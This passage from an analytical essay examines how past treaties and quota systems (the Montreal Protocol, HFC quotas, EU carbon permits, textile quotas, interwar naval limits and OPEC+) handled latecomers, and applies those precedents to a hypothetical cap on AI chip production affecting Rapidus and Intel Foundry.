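The evidence is suggestive but thin. UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (1990) listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had supplied complete figures for 1986. But UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) noted that the Soviet figures, including 121,784 tonnes of CFCs, were labelled as data for 1990 and that this needed clarification.

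The Soviet figure cannot have been a record of the whole of 1990, because the secretariat already had nearly the same number in May of that year. Its May 1990 total for the Soviet Union, East Germany and Hungary was within 2 per cent of the three countries' total in the 1991 report. The Soviet figure may have been a forecast that included plants due to open by December, which Article 2(6) would have let the Soviet Union count. The secretariat did not offer that explanation, and a clerical mistake is also possible. Production figures might settle the question, but the secretariat treated them as confidential.

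If the Soviet Union did claim a credit, it had little room under the ceiling. The CFCs it reported came to about 0.43 kilograms per person. The ceiling also covered halons, which the treaty weights at three to ten times their tonnage, so the 5,100 tonnes of halons in the Soviet report would have taken up most or all of what remained.

#### A credit that lost its value

Article 2(6) permanently raised a country's baseline, but the parties later sped up the cuts to the production limits calculated from it. The table shows how much a plant with a credit of 10,000 tonnes added to its country's yearly production limit under the 1987 schedule and under the faster one that the parties had adopted by 1992. It excludes the extra production allowed for developing countries.

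| | 1987 schedule (tonnes) | Later schedule (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 and 1992 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1993 | 10,000, then 8,000 from July | 10,000 |
| 1994 and 1995 | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| 1996 to June 1998 | 8,000 | 0 |
| From July 1998 | 5,000 | 0 |

The owners of a plant finished at the end of 1990 could therefore have expected to run it indefinitely at half its output or more, but instead they had five years. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, attributes Russia's difficulty in meeting the 1996 deadline to the collapse of the Soviet economy and institutions while the limits were tightening. He does not mention new factories as a cause, though they may have made closure harder.

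The parties later extended the credit to a second list of chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride. This seems to have had no effect, because in the amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the credit still adds to a country's 1986 production, while the limits on the second list are based on 1989 levels.

A construction credit of this kind protects an investment that a government had already made when the talks began, and its total is limited because the qualifying plants are already planned. Its deadline disadvantages anyone whose plant is late, as new chip plants often are.

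### Moving output between countries

The Protocol also let countries open or expand a plant by taking over another country's production limit. Under the original Article 2(5), a country that had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could transfer production to another party or receive it from one, as long as their total production stayed within their combined limits.

The negotiators were thinking more about closing old plants than opening new ones. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's control measures for the United States, explained the reasoning in an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections. He said that companies do not run a chemical plant below about 70 per cent of capacity, but close plants one at a time and run the others at around 90 per cent.

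Suppose five countries each have one plant that can make 20,000 tonnes, and the treaty cuts each country's limit to 10,000. All five plants would run at half capacity unless the countries could transfer their limits. Transfers would let two plants close and the other three share the total of 50,000 tonnes, running at 83 per cent of capacity. The ozone layer would be no worse off, and the companies would save the cost of two plants.

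The parties later dropped the 25,000-tonne threshold. Under the amended article, any party may transfer any part of its production limit to any other party, for one or more control periods, if both notify the secretariat of the terms. In principle this suits a latecomer very well, because it could start from zero without raising the total, but it must find a seller. An incumbent that is already shutting plants will sell its limit cheaply, while one that expects the product to become scarcer has good reason to keep it, particularly if the buyer is a future competitor.

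Producing under rights transferred from another country also did not always help a country build a record of its own. The parties based each industrial country's later allowance on its average output for developing countries in 1995 to 1997. They counted any production rights it had transferred away as its own output and left out any it had acquired. A country that had temporarily transferred its rights therefore kept the credit for them, and the country that had used them got none. This stopped countries from using a temporary transfer to gain a permanent share, but it also meant that a newcomer could produce under acquired rights for years without that output counting towards a later allowance.

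### Reserves for new firms

Governments that sign a treaty have to divide their national limit among companies. If they base shares on past sales, a new company gets none. When the United States and the European Union began to cut HFCs, the refrigerant gases covered by the Kigali Amendment, both set aside part of the total for newcomers.

#### A small pool in the United States

In December 2020 the US Congress ordered an 85 per cent cut in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the quota rules the following year. It measured HFCs by their warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For 2022 it held back 7.5 million tonnes of consumption quota, which a company needs to import the gases. That was under 3 per cent of the national limit of about 273 million tonnes.

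New importers had to share this pool with some existing businesses that the EPA had missed when it collected data for the main allocation. Each newcomer could get at most 200,000 tonnes, enough to import about 140 tonnes of HFC-134a, then the most common gas in car air conditioners. Thirty-seven newcomers receiving the maximum would have used almost the entire pool.

A company did not qualify as new if it shared owners or had family ties with a firm that already had quota, or had been affiliated with one in the previous five years. The EPA wrote these conditions before it gave out any quota, and it could learn from the European experience.

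The agency ran this competition only once. Companies that entered through the pool received ordinary quota in later years, which shrank along with everyone else's as the national limit fell. Anyone who wanted to start importing HFCs in 2024 had to buy quota from an existing holder.

Even a generous pool for newcomers does not help a firm that has already entered and is growing fast. For 2024 to 2028, the EPA based shares on sales up to 2019. IGas, an importer that had expanded rapidly, could not use a reserve for newcomers and lacked an incumbent's long record. It argued in court that the agency should also have counted 2020. In 2025 a federal appeals court sided with the agency, which had reasons to think 2020 was an unusual year.

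#### How the European reserve filled with applicants

The EU's quota system started in 2015 with a larger reserve. An established importer or producer received a quota equal to 89 per cent of its average past sales, reduced each year in line with the overall limit. The other 11 per cent went into the reserve. Anybody, including established firms that wanted more than their main quota, could apply for a share of it by declaring how much they expected to sell.

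Officials divided the reserve by the number of applicants. Each applicant got the amount it had asked for or an equal share, whichever was smaller, and officials then shared out the remainder in the same way. Equal shares protect a small firm from a large one that asks for a huge amount, but they also reward anyone who can apply more than once.

Suppose the reserve of 12 million tonnes is split equally among 400 companies that each want more than an equal share. Each gets 30,000 tonnes. If one of them sets up nine subsidiaries and all nine apply, there are 409 applicants and each gets about 29,300 tonnes. The parent and its subsidiaries together get about 293,000 tonnes, nearly ten times what the parent would have had alone. The other 399 companies each lose about 2 per cent, too little for most of them to complain about.

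Registering another importer cost almost nothing, and quota quickly became more valuable. In 2018 the EU cut its limit from 93 to 63 per cent of the starting level, and the prices of some refrigerants rose to many times their level before the cuts. The number of companies with quota grew from a few hundred in the first year to more than a thousand by 2018 and roughly 2,000 by the early 2020s. Some were real businesses, but officials found that many applicants were related to one another.

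The growing number of companies made the reserve much less useful to the firms it was meant for. In 2018 it held about 12.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Split among 1,000 companies, that came to 12,700 tonnes each, or about nine tonnes of HFC-134a, which a serious new importer would struggle to build a business on.

The EU tightened the rules in stages. Even in the first version, a company with quota only from the reserve could not sell the right to import on its own, while established firms could transfer theirs. In 2019 the European Commission ruled that companies with the same ultimate owner would count as a single applicant. Under a 2024 regulation, applicants need three consecutive years of experience in trading chemicals or servicing the relevant equipment, and every quota holder pays €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A share of 12,700 tonnes that used to be free would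 now cost about €38,000.

Each fix made the reserve less open. Requiring three years' experience keeps out shell companies, but also a chemist who has just started a firm. The ownership rule seems the best measure, because it targets the abuse directly and requires only some paperwork from honest newcomers. It works less well where people can hide who owns a company or ask a cousin to apply, which is presumably why the Americans also asked about families.

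The European system did have one advantage for newcomers once they had entered the market. Officials recalculated the record of past sales every three years, using only sales since 2015. A company that entered through the reserve in 2015 could therefore get a main quota from 2018, which reduced the incumbents' shares.

Fake applicants would be a smaller problem for a limit on factories than for one on refrigerants, because filing a registration form is not enough to create a chip plant. Dividing the limit equally among applicants would be a bigger problem. A refrigerant importer can use nine tonnes of gas, but a factory that needs most of its planned output to cover its costs may be better off producing nothing than producing a tenth of that output.

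#### New plants in the European carbon market

The EU's carbon market requires factories and power stations to hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From 2013 to 2020 the EU put 5 per cent of all permits, about 780 million, into a new entrants' reserve. It sold 300 million of them to pay for renewable energy and carbon capture projects, which left 480 million for new plants and large expansions of old ones.

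Officials based each plant's free permits from this reserve on the plant's capacity and a benchmark. For most products, the benchmark reflected the emissions of the most efficient tenth of European plants. A new cement works that emitted more than the benchmark had to buy the rest of its permits. Setting up two companies to own one kiln would not have brought more free permits, because the allocation depended on the kiln, not on the number of applicants.

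Factories claimed well under half of the 480 million permits, mainly because industry had little reason to expand after the financial crisis. The EU carried some of the leftover permits into the next reserve and held others back from the market. The surplus shows how hard it is to choose a reserve's size in advance. The last plant to apply gets nothing if the reserve is too small, but a reserve that is too large makes incumbents cut output for factories that nobody builds.

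The reserve made it cheaper to open a new plant, but a plant could always have opened without it by buying permits. Many economists think the reserve should not have lowered the cost of entry. Plants received free permits when they opened and lost them when they closed, so the system in effect paid companies to have factories. In the market's early years, Germany gave a new coal-fired power station roughly twice as many free permits per unit of electricity as a new gas-fired one, which weakened the reason for having a carbon market.

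When the United States capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, Congress gave nearly all the permits free to existing plants and expected most later ones to buy theirs. To reassure new generators that incumbents could not shut them out by refusing to sell, the EPA held back about 2.8 per cent of permits each year, mostly for a public auction. An active private market soon developed, and new generators could find sellers without the auction. The market worked because hundreds of plants held permits and many had cheap ways to cut emissions. If only three or four parties held permits, as would be the case for advanced chips, an auction might be a newcomer's only reliable source.

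### Growth rates for textile quotas

The longest experiment with growth rates began in 1974, when most of the main textile-trading countries joined the Multi-Fibre Arrangement. It let rich countries limit imports of cloth and clothing from particular developing countries when those imports disrupted their markets. Each quota limited sales to one market, so an exporter could still produce as much as it liked to sell at home or elsewhere. But the rich markets were so important that the quotas worked much like limits on production.

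In return for accepting quotas, exporters got a promise of growth. A quota had to start at no less than the recent level of trade and then normally rise by at least 6 per cent a year. The Arrangement also gave latecomers better terms. Importing countries were normally supposed to avoid restricting small suppliers. If a developing country was new to a line of textiles, its quota was not to be based on its past exports and was to grow faster than usual.

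The drafters had good reason not to rely on 6 per cent annual growth alone, because it adds little to a small quota. After ten years, a country that started at 1 million shirts a year can sell 790,000 more, while one that started at 100 million can sell 79 million more. At 6 per cent, a quota takes 12 years to double and almost 40 to grow tenfold.

Faster quota growth helps a small supplier only slowly. A supplier whose quota is a hundredth the size of a large competitor's needs about 44 years to catch up, even if its quota grows by 12 per cent a year and the competitor's by only 1 per cent. A new exporter therefore gains far more from a sensible starting quota than from a high growth rate, which makes the exemption from past performance the most valuable of these promises. It was also the vaguest, because the Arrangement did not specify what should replace past exports as the basis for a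 quota.

#### What importing countries actually granted

Large exporters often got much less than 6 per cent. The Arrangement allowed lower rates in exceptional cases. When governments renewed it in 1977, the European Community insisted on a clause permitting "reasonable departures" from its terms. The Community then set overall ceilings for the most sensitive products and cut some quotas for Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan below their recent sales. For some of these products it allowed growth of less than 2 per cent a year. In 1986 the United States made agreements with the same three exporters that held most of their growth to about 1 per cent or less.

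The quotas held the largest exporters to slow growth partly to leave room for poorer suppliers. Under an overall ceiling, Sri Lanka's exports could grow faster only if Hong Kong's grew more slowly, and the Community was fairly open about this. But the main purpose of the quotas was to protect European and American textile workers, and slow growth for the largest exporters helped do that too.

Small suppliers did better on average, though the promise not to restrict them was unreliable. Bangladesh had almost no clothing exports when a local company, Desh, went into partnership with Daewoo of South Korea in 1979. Daewoo faced quotas on exports from South Korea and wanted to produce in a country without them. It trained about 130 Desh workers in Korea, and many of them later left to start or manage other factories. Within a few years Bangladesh had hundreds of clothing factories. In 1985 the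 United States imposed quotas on Bangladesh, although its exports were still tiny compared with Hong Kong's.

The quotas on South Korea created the Bangladeshi industry by giving an established producer a reason to teach a newcomer its trade. Once that industry succeeded, it faced a quota too. An exemption for small suppliers lasts only while they stay small, and the Arrangement let importing countries judge when a supplier was no longer small.

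Bangladesh's clothing industry could not have grown so fast if clothing were harder to make. Daewoo's trainees needed only months to learn the work and the machines were cheap, so a few hundred people were enough to start an industry. By contrast, engineers who learn a chip process still need a factory costing billions.

#### A faster rate of growth for the rate of growth

In 1995 governments began a ten-year plan to abolish the quotas. Until a quota disappeared, its growth rate was to increase in three steps, by 16, 25 and then 27 per cent. These increases applied to the rate itself, so exporters with low rates gained very little.

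| Growth rate of the quota | Before 1995 | From 1995 | From 1998 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supplier with a high rate | 6% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| Ordinary supplier with a low rate | 1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Small supplier with a high rate | 6% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 12.1% |

The small suppliers in the last row were countries with no more than 1.2 per cent of an importer's total quotas. They moved one step ahead of the others, which gave them about one extra percentage point a year by the end. On a quota of a million shirts, that meant about 10,000 more shirts in a year, perhaps a few days' work for one large factory.

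The importing countries mostly kept to these rates, which were easy to calculate and left little room for dispute. They had more freedom to choose which quotas to abolish first, and they started with products they had barely restricted, leaving most of the important clothing quotas until the last day of 2004. After the quotas ended, China's exports surged, and the EU and the United States restricted them again for a few years. Bangladesh's clothing exports also kept growing, although many people had expected China to take over smaller suppliers' trade.

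## What happens when a rising producer thinks its share is too small?

Textile exporters had little power over their quotas because the importing countries controlled the ports, but a country that builds its own warships or pumps its own oil can stop complying whenever it likes. Japan and Germany left naval agreements in the 1930s, and Angola and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) left the oil producers' group OPEC in the 2020s. Japan, Angola and the UAE had asked for more than they got, but Germany had proposed its own share and had not yet used it up.

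### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

In 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. At a conference in Washington that November, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping many ships and keeping the three fleets at roughly their existing proportions, which he put at 5:5:3.

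Japan wanted tonnage equal to 70 per cent of America's, not 60. Its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific had to be 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet to be sure of winning. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent, just under that threshold, and 1.67 times at 60 per cent.

Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for two concessions, both in the treaty text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). In one of them, Article XIX, the three powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The ban covered the Philippines and Guam for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa and several island chains for Japan. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight thousands of miles from its main base in Hawaii, which made 60 per cent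 worth more to Japan than it looked.

The other concession was a single battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete and kept it. In turn, the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. The long-term limits for the United States, Britain and Japan rose from the 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons that Hughes had proposed to 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000. Japan had asked for something like a construction credit, but it received only 15,000 of the extra 65,000 tons, and the two incumbents received the rest.

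### Japan gets nearly 70 per cent, then asks for parity

The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build, so the navies began competing to build more. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan set totals for smaller warships too. Japan got much better terms than it had on battleships.

| | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
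|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 70% |

The United States also agreed to finish its last three heavy cruisers late, which would keep Japan above 70 per cent in that class until the treaty expired. The battleship ratio stayed at 60 per cent.

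Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted these terms over the objections of the navy's chief of staff. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died the following year. Over the next few years, officers who opposed the treaties gained control of the navy and forced out many of the treaties' supporters.

In October 1934 Japanese delegates in London demanded parity through a "common upper limit" for all the powers. The World War II Multimedia Database recounts that the American naval attaché in Tokyo had warned of this demand in September. Britain and the United States refused. Both had to keep fleets in several oceans, so equal totals would have given Japan the strongest navy in the western Pacific.

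On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. The covering message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, described the Japanese government's policy as "discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the Washington and London limits expired that December.

Nobody disputed Japan's right to leave. In the *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Hull accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. An American telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian contrasts this with Japan's conduct in China, which had broken a different treaty.

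#### Did the ratio drive Japan out?

To explain its decision to leave, Japan's government complained of "our inferior ratio", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Full Security*, and argued that new ships and aircraft had made the old limits unsafe. Senior naval officers rejoiced at the decision, the Poverty Bay Herald's *To Be Renounced* (1934) reported.

But Japan's ratio had been 60 per cent since 1922, so it cannot by itself explain why Japan left when it did. The main change was in Japanese policy. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. The navy's demand had also grown. It wanted 70 per cent in 1921, got nearly that for smaller warships in 1930, and wanted 100 per cent in 1934.

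One fact supporting the Japanese explanation is that the 60 per cent ratio began to matter more in March 1934, when Congress authorised building up to the treaty limits. For years before that, the United States had not built all the ships it was entitled to, so Japan's fleet was stronger relative to America's than the treaty figures suggested. Even so, a somewhat larger share would probably not have kept Japan in. Its government had come to want dominance in East Asia, which the United States and Britain were never going to write into a treaty.

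Leaving also turned out badly for Japan. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led its delegation in 1921, had accepted 60 per cent largely because he thought Japan would lose an unlimited race against American industry. Under Article XXIII, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so Japan's withdrawal also freed the United States. In 1940 one act of Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than four times Japan's old battleship limit.

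### Germany's 35 per cent

The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a small fleet and no submarines. By 1935 Germany was openly rearming, and Britain decided to accept some growth in the German fleet if Germany agreed to a limit. The two governments settled the terms in an exchange of letters on 18 June, without consulting France, which had also signed the treaty they were setting aside.

Under the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), the German fleet could grow to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's naval tonnage. The ratio was permanent, so if Britain added 100,000 tons, Germany could add 35,000. A latecomer with this kind of limit can keep its proportion as the incumbent grows, and the incumbent can restrict the latecomer's growth only by restricting its own.

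Under a separate rule for submarines, Germany could build up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage. It could go to 100 per cent if it decided that circumstances required this, after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion". Any extra submarines still had to fit within the overall 35 per cent limit. In December 1938 Germany gave notice that it would use this right. British officers travelled to Berlin to discuss this, but they had no means of refusing under the agreement.

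Four months later, Germany renounced the whole agreement. In its memorandum of 27 April 1939, the German Government (1939) blamed a British policy of "encirclement". Britain had promised to defend Poland four weeks earlier. The memorandum contains no complaint that 35 per cent was too little.

Germany had also not reached its ceiling for battleships. Hoerber (2009), in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939*, lists seven German ships in service by April 1939. They came to about 126,000 tons, or 24 per cent of the 525,000 tons he gives for the Commonwealth. Two more, the *Bismarck* and the *Tirpitz*, would bring the total to 210,000 tons, or 40 per cent, which was over the limit. In January 1939 Hitler had approved a building plan that went far beyond it.

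Historians disagree about what Hitler wanted from the agreement. Hoerber sees it as a failed step towards a lasting alliance with Britain. German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty* states that Hitler never considered the terms binding. Within two weeks of the signing, he had assured his naval commander that Germany would eventually build a full-strength fleet and use it against Britain. On either reading, the agreement did not end because of the size of Germany's share, and a larger share would only have let Germany build more ships legally before the war.

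The British Government's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) correctly stated that the agreement was permanent and had no clause allowing one side to withdraw, but this made no difference. Germany left without warning, whereas Japan had used an exit clause and given two years' warning.

### How oil producers set their baselines

OPEC, founded in 1960, has coordinated its output since 2016 with Russia and several other producers in a group known as OPEC+. OPEC's stated aims include stable oil markets and an efficient supply, but it limits production mainly to support prices, not to prevent a shared harm. If the limits collapsed, oil would become cheaper, which most of the world would welcome.

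Each country's quota is its baseline minus an agreed cut. Suppose two countries can each pump 4 million barrels a day, but one has a baseline of 4 million while the other, which expanded recently, still has a baseline of 3.2 million. After a 10 per cent cut, the first may produce 3.6 million, which leaves 10 per cent of its capacity idle, while the second may produce 2.88 million, which leaves 28 per cent idle. The second country has paid for wells it cannot use, and leaving them idle mainly benefits other producers by keeping prices up.

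The UAE was in roughly this position. In 2020 OPEC+ used October 2018 output as the baseline for most members, which gave the UAE about 3.17 million barrels a day. The UAE had been spending heavily to expand, and in July 2021 it blocked a deal that would have extended the old baselines. Its energy minister complained that a third of its capacity was idle. The UAE asked for 3.8 million barrels a day and settled for 3.5 million, a gain of about 330,000. As with the *Mutsu*, other parties received concessions in return for their consent. OPEC+ also raised the baselines of Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait by a total of 1.3 million barrels a day.

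According to Reuters (2025), OPEC+ let the UAE raise its quota by another 300,000 barrels a day in 2025, on top of the increases that other members got as the group relaxed its cuts.

### Angola leaves, then the UAE

Angola left OPEC on 1 January 2024 after the group gave it a lower target than it had requested (Argus, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025). The target was 1.11 million barrels a day, and Angola had wanted 1.18 million. It was hardly a rising producer, since its old offshore fields were declining and it was pumping about 1.1 million at the time. Its output did not rise after it left, and by 2025 was closer to 1 million. Angola seems to have left over a limit that was barely restricting it, perhaps because a low official figure might discourage the investors it needed, or because it resented how larger members had imposed the figure.

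The UAE had a much stronger complaint. Its stated capacity had reached 4.85 million barrels a day, but it was producing around 3.6 million before the war with Iran, according to Rigzone's *UAE Withdraws from OPEC, OPEC+*. On 28 April 2026 it announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. In a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the UAE cited a review of its current and future capacity and referred to "even greater sacrifices for the benefit of all".

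It had not returned by the end of November, when Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, reported on the group's latest meeting. *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) attributes its departure to anger at Saudi-led quotas.

The quota was not limiting the UAE when it left, though. The war had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, and in March Emirati output had fallen to 2.2 million barrels a day, far below its quota. The government was presumably thinking about the years after the war. It was also on bad terms with Saudi Arabia, which had backed rival forces in Yemen. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, writes that years of growing tension had signalled the decision.

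By September the UAE was pumping 3.917 million barrels a day, according to OPEC's figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). That was 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed in May. The International Energy Agency's estimate was higher, at 4.4 million. The Emirati state oil company disputes the data but has not offered its own figures. One analyst told Reuters that leaving OPEC had clearly helped. Another mainly credited the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours did. Most of the neighbours that stayed in OPEC+ were producing less than their quotas, so the war limited their output more than the agreement did.

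The quota is still the best single explanation for the UAE's exit. The UAE had fought over its baseline for at least five years and had spent billions on capacity it could not use. It left so that it could use that capacity. The war and the quarrel with Saudi Arabia help explain why it left in 2026 rather than in 2021.

### Can outside assessors settle the argument?

OPEC+ was already trying to fix the problem when the UAE left. In November 2025 ministers agreed to replace the old baselines with each member's "maximum sustainable capacity". According to Argus, this is the average maximum output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. Outside firms would measure it between January and September 2026, and members could ask for a new assessment every year.

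The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton got most of the assessment work. An article on its website, *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025), explains that the old baselines no longer matched what members could produce. The Gulf states had invested heavily, while some African producers' capacity had declined. Because of sanctions, a non-U.S. firm would assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran's figure would be its average output from August to October 2026, so Iran would lose credit for any production that the war had stopped.

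OPEC members have good reason to distrust one another's figures. In the 1980s, when they were discussing whether to link quotas to oil reserves, several suddenly reported far larger reserves without announcing comparable discoveries, and the UAE's figure roughly tripled. Such claims are harder to sustain when an outside engineer can inspect the fields and the test data.

Even honest assessors have to make judgements, because capacity depends on how it is defined. OPEC uses the highest rate a country could reach within 90 days, while the US Energy Information Administration allows a year and assumes no disruption. A field that needs six months of repairs therefore counts only under the American definition. Russia pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026 against a quota of almost 10 million, and its assessors have to decide whether the shortfall is permanent. Jorge Leon of the consultancy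 Rystad Energy, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, said that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary.

The first assessment has not settled the argument. Iraq says it can sustain 5.2 million barrels a day, while the consultants put its capacity at 4.9 million, according to Astakhova and colleagues, or 5 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If quotas were 90 per cent of capacity, Iraq's own figure would allow it 270,000 more barrels a day than the 4.9 million estimate, worth almost $8 billion a year at $80 a barrel. Kazakhstan also thinks its figure is too low.

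Iraq delayed the assessment at the meeting on 29 November 2026. OPEC+ kept its existing targets, which delegates said would last through the first quarter of 2027, and postponed using the new figures until June 2027. Iraq has warned that it may leave. In June 2026, its officials had considered leaving but planned to stay and press for a higher quota, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Iraq to consider all options if OPEC quota is not raised* (2026).

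Basing quotas on capacity also encourages members to build more of it. Saudi Arabia's energy minister praised the new system because it "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning in wells and fields. But if every member expands capacity by a tenth and the total quota stays the same, no member's quota changes, and all of them have paid for equipment that sits idle. Under a cap on AI chips, a capacity baseline would give governments the same reason to subsidise factories that sit partly idle.

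### What a few departures can establish

| | Share in dispute | Was the limit binding at the time? | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1934 | 60% of the American battleship fleet | Increasingly | Two years |
| Germany, 1939 | 35% of the British fleet | Not yet for battleships | None |
| Angola, 2023 | 1.11 million barrels a day, against 1.18 million requested | Barely | 11 days |
| UAE, 2026 | About 3.45 million barrels a day, against capacity of 4.85 million | Not during the war, but before it | Three days |

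The size of a share predicts exit poorly in these four cases. Germany and Angola had little to gain immediately from higher limits when they left. Japan left after its overall position had improved. Only the UAE fits the pattern of a producer that outgrew its quota and left. A larger allowance can keep a latecomer in a treaty only if the allowance is what the latecomer cares about most.

Fixed shares seem to become harder to defend as the figures behind them age. The Washington ratio reflected the fleets of 1921, and the UAE's quota was based on its output in one month of 2018. Both made some sense when negotiators chose them, but years later the country concerned saw each as a ranking it had no way to improve.

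Scheduled revision helps less than one might expect. Japan used a planned conference to make demands the other countries would not accept. The UAE left about five months before assessors were due to finish a study that would probably have favoured it, but Iraq has so far stayed to contest its figure. A revision date gives a dissatisfied country a reason to wait only if it expects to win, and one member's objection can make OPEC+ miss the date.

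Exit rules affected what happened after a departure. Japan's notice ended the naval limits for everybody, so it lost the benefit of American restraint. The UAE left OPEC+ while the others stayed bound, so in normal times it could sell more oil at a price that their cuts helped support. Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) found the group surprisingly able to act three months later, although the quarrel over quotas continued. A treaty that collapses when one party leaves gives each party a stronger reason to stay, but it also lets any of them destroy the limit, which is a serious drawback when the limit exists to prevent a shared danger.

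The four departures don't show how often a small share drives countries out, because they exclude countries that complained and stayed. France accepted a battleship limit a third the size of Britain's in 1922 and never gave notice of withdrawal. Kazakhstan has repeatedly produced more than its OPEC+ quota without leaving, which may be the most common response. Three of the four departures also happened during war or preparation for war, which may have contributed, just as politics outside the agreement ended the limits on Iran's uranium enrichment. Nobody can know whether Japan would have stayed in 1934 with a 70 per cent ratio in battleships, or the UAE in 2026 with a quota of 4.5 million barrels.

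## Which allowances would fit Rapidus and Intel Foundry?

If governments capped the output of AI chips, a small set-aside would probably suit Rapidus and Intel better than any other allowance in the earlier treaties. It gives a share to a firm with no production record without raising the total. It would work for Rapidus only if the company could fill the rest of its plant with chips the cap doesn't cover. Intel already has the machines and would mainly need permission to use them.

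The conclusions in this section are inferences from precedent. No government has tried any of these allowances on a chip plant, and economists have studied the costs of such plants only in markets without a cap.

### Six questions

An allowance for these two companies has to pass six tests:

1. Does it give anything to a firm with no past output?
2. Does it keep the total fixed?
3. Does the case for it depend on the recipient being poor?
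4. Does it end?
5. Can inspectors check it?
6. Would incumbents and their governments accept it?

| | Helps a firm at zero | Total stays fixed | Needs a poor recipient | Ends | Inspectors can check | Incumbents accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage growth | No | No | No | If dated | Yes | Probably |
| Grace period | Yes | No | On fairness grounds | If the date holds | Yes | Unlikely without a ceiling |
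| Later baseline | If the plant opens in time | Only if scaled back | No | No | Yes, but firms can pad output | Unlikely |
| Construction credit | If building has begun | Only if scaled back | No | No | Mostly | If they can claim it too |
| Set-aside | Yes | Yes | No | If dated | Yes | If small |
| Small-plant exemption | Yes | No | No | When the plant grows | Yes | If few qualify |
| Purchased quota | If someone sells | Yes | No | With the contract | Yes | Each seller decides |
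| Payment | Money only | Yes | Under the Multilateral Fund | With the last instalment | Yes | Depends who pays |
| Technology transfer | Skills only | Yes | Usually | No | Hardly | Unlikely |
| Guaranteed chip supply | Chips only | Yes | No | With the promise | Not before a crisis | Probably |

The last column is guesswork about politics, but the other columns are more certain. Only a set-aside or a purchased quota would let Rapidus produce without raising the total or requiring another rule to scale back everyone's production. A purchase needs a willing seller, though, and TSMC is unlikely to be one.

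### An invented cap on AI wafers

Suppose governments cap world production of AI wafers at 1,200,000 a year. Intel starts with 12,000, Rapidus with none, and all other producers together with 1,188,000. These figures are invented.

| Yearly limit (wafers) | Others | Intel | Rapidus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1,188,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| 6% growth for all, after five years | 1,589,810 | 16,060 | 0 | 1,605,870 |
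| Construction credits of 60,000 each for Intel and Rapidus | 1,188,000 | 72,000 | 60,000 | 1,320,000 |
| The same credits, scaled back to the cap | 1,080,000 | 65,455 | 54,545 | 1,200,000 |
| 3% set-aside, split equally | 1,152,360 | 29,640 | 18,000 | 1,200,000 |

Growth of 6 per cent a year, the usual rate in the textile agreements, raises the total by a third in five years. The other producers get 99 per cent of the increase and Rapidus gets none of it.

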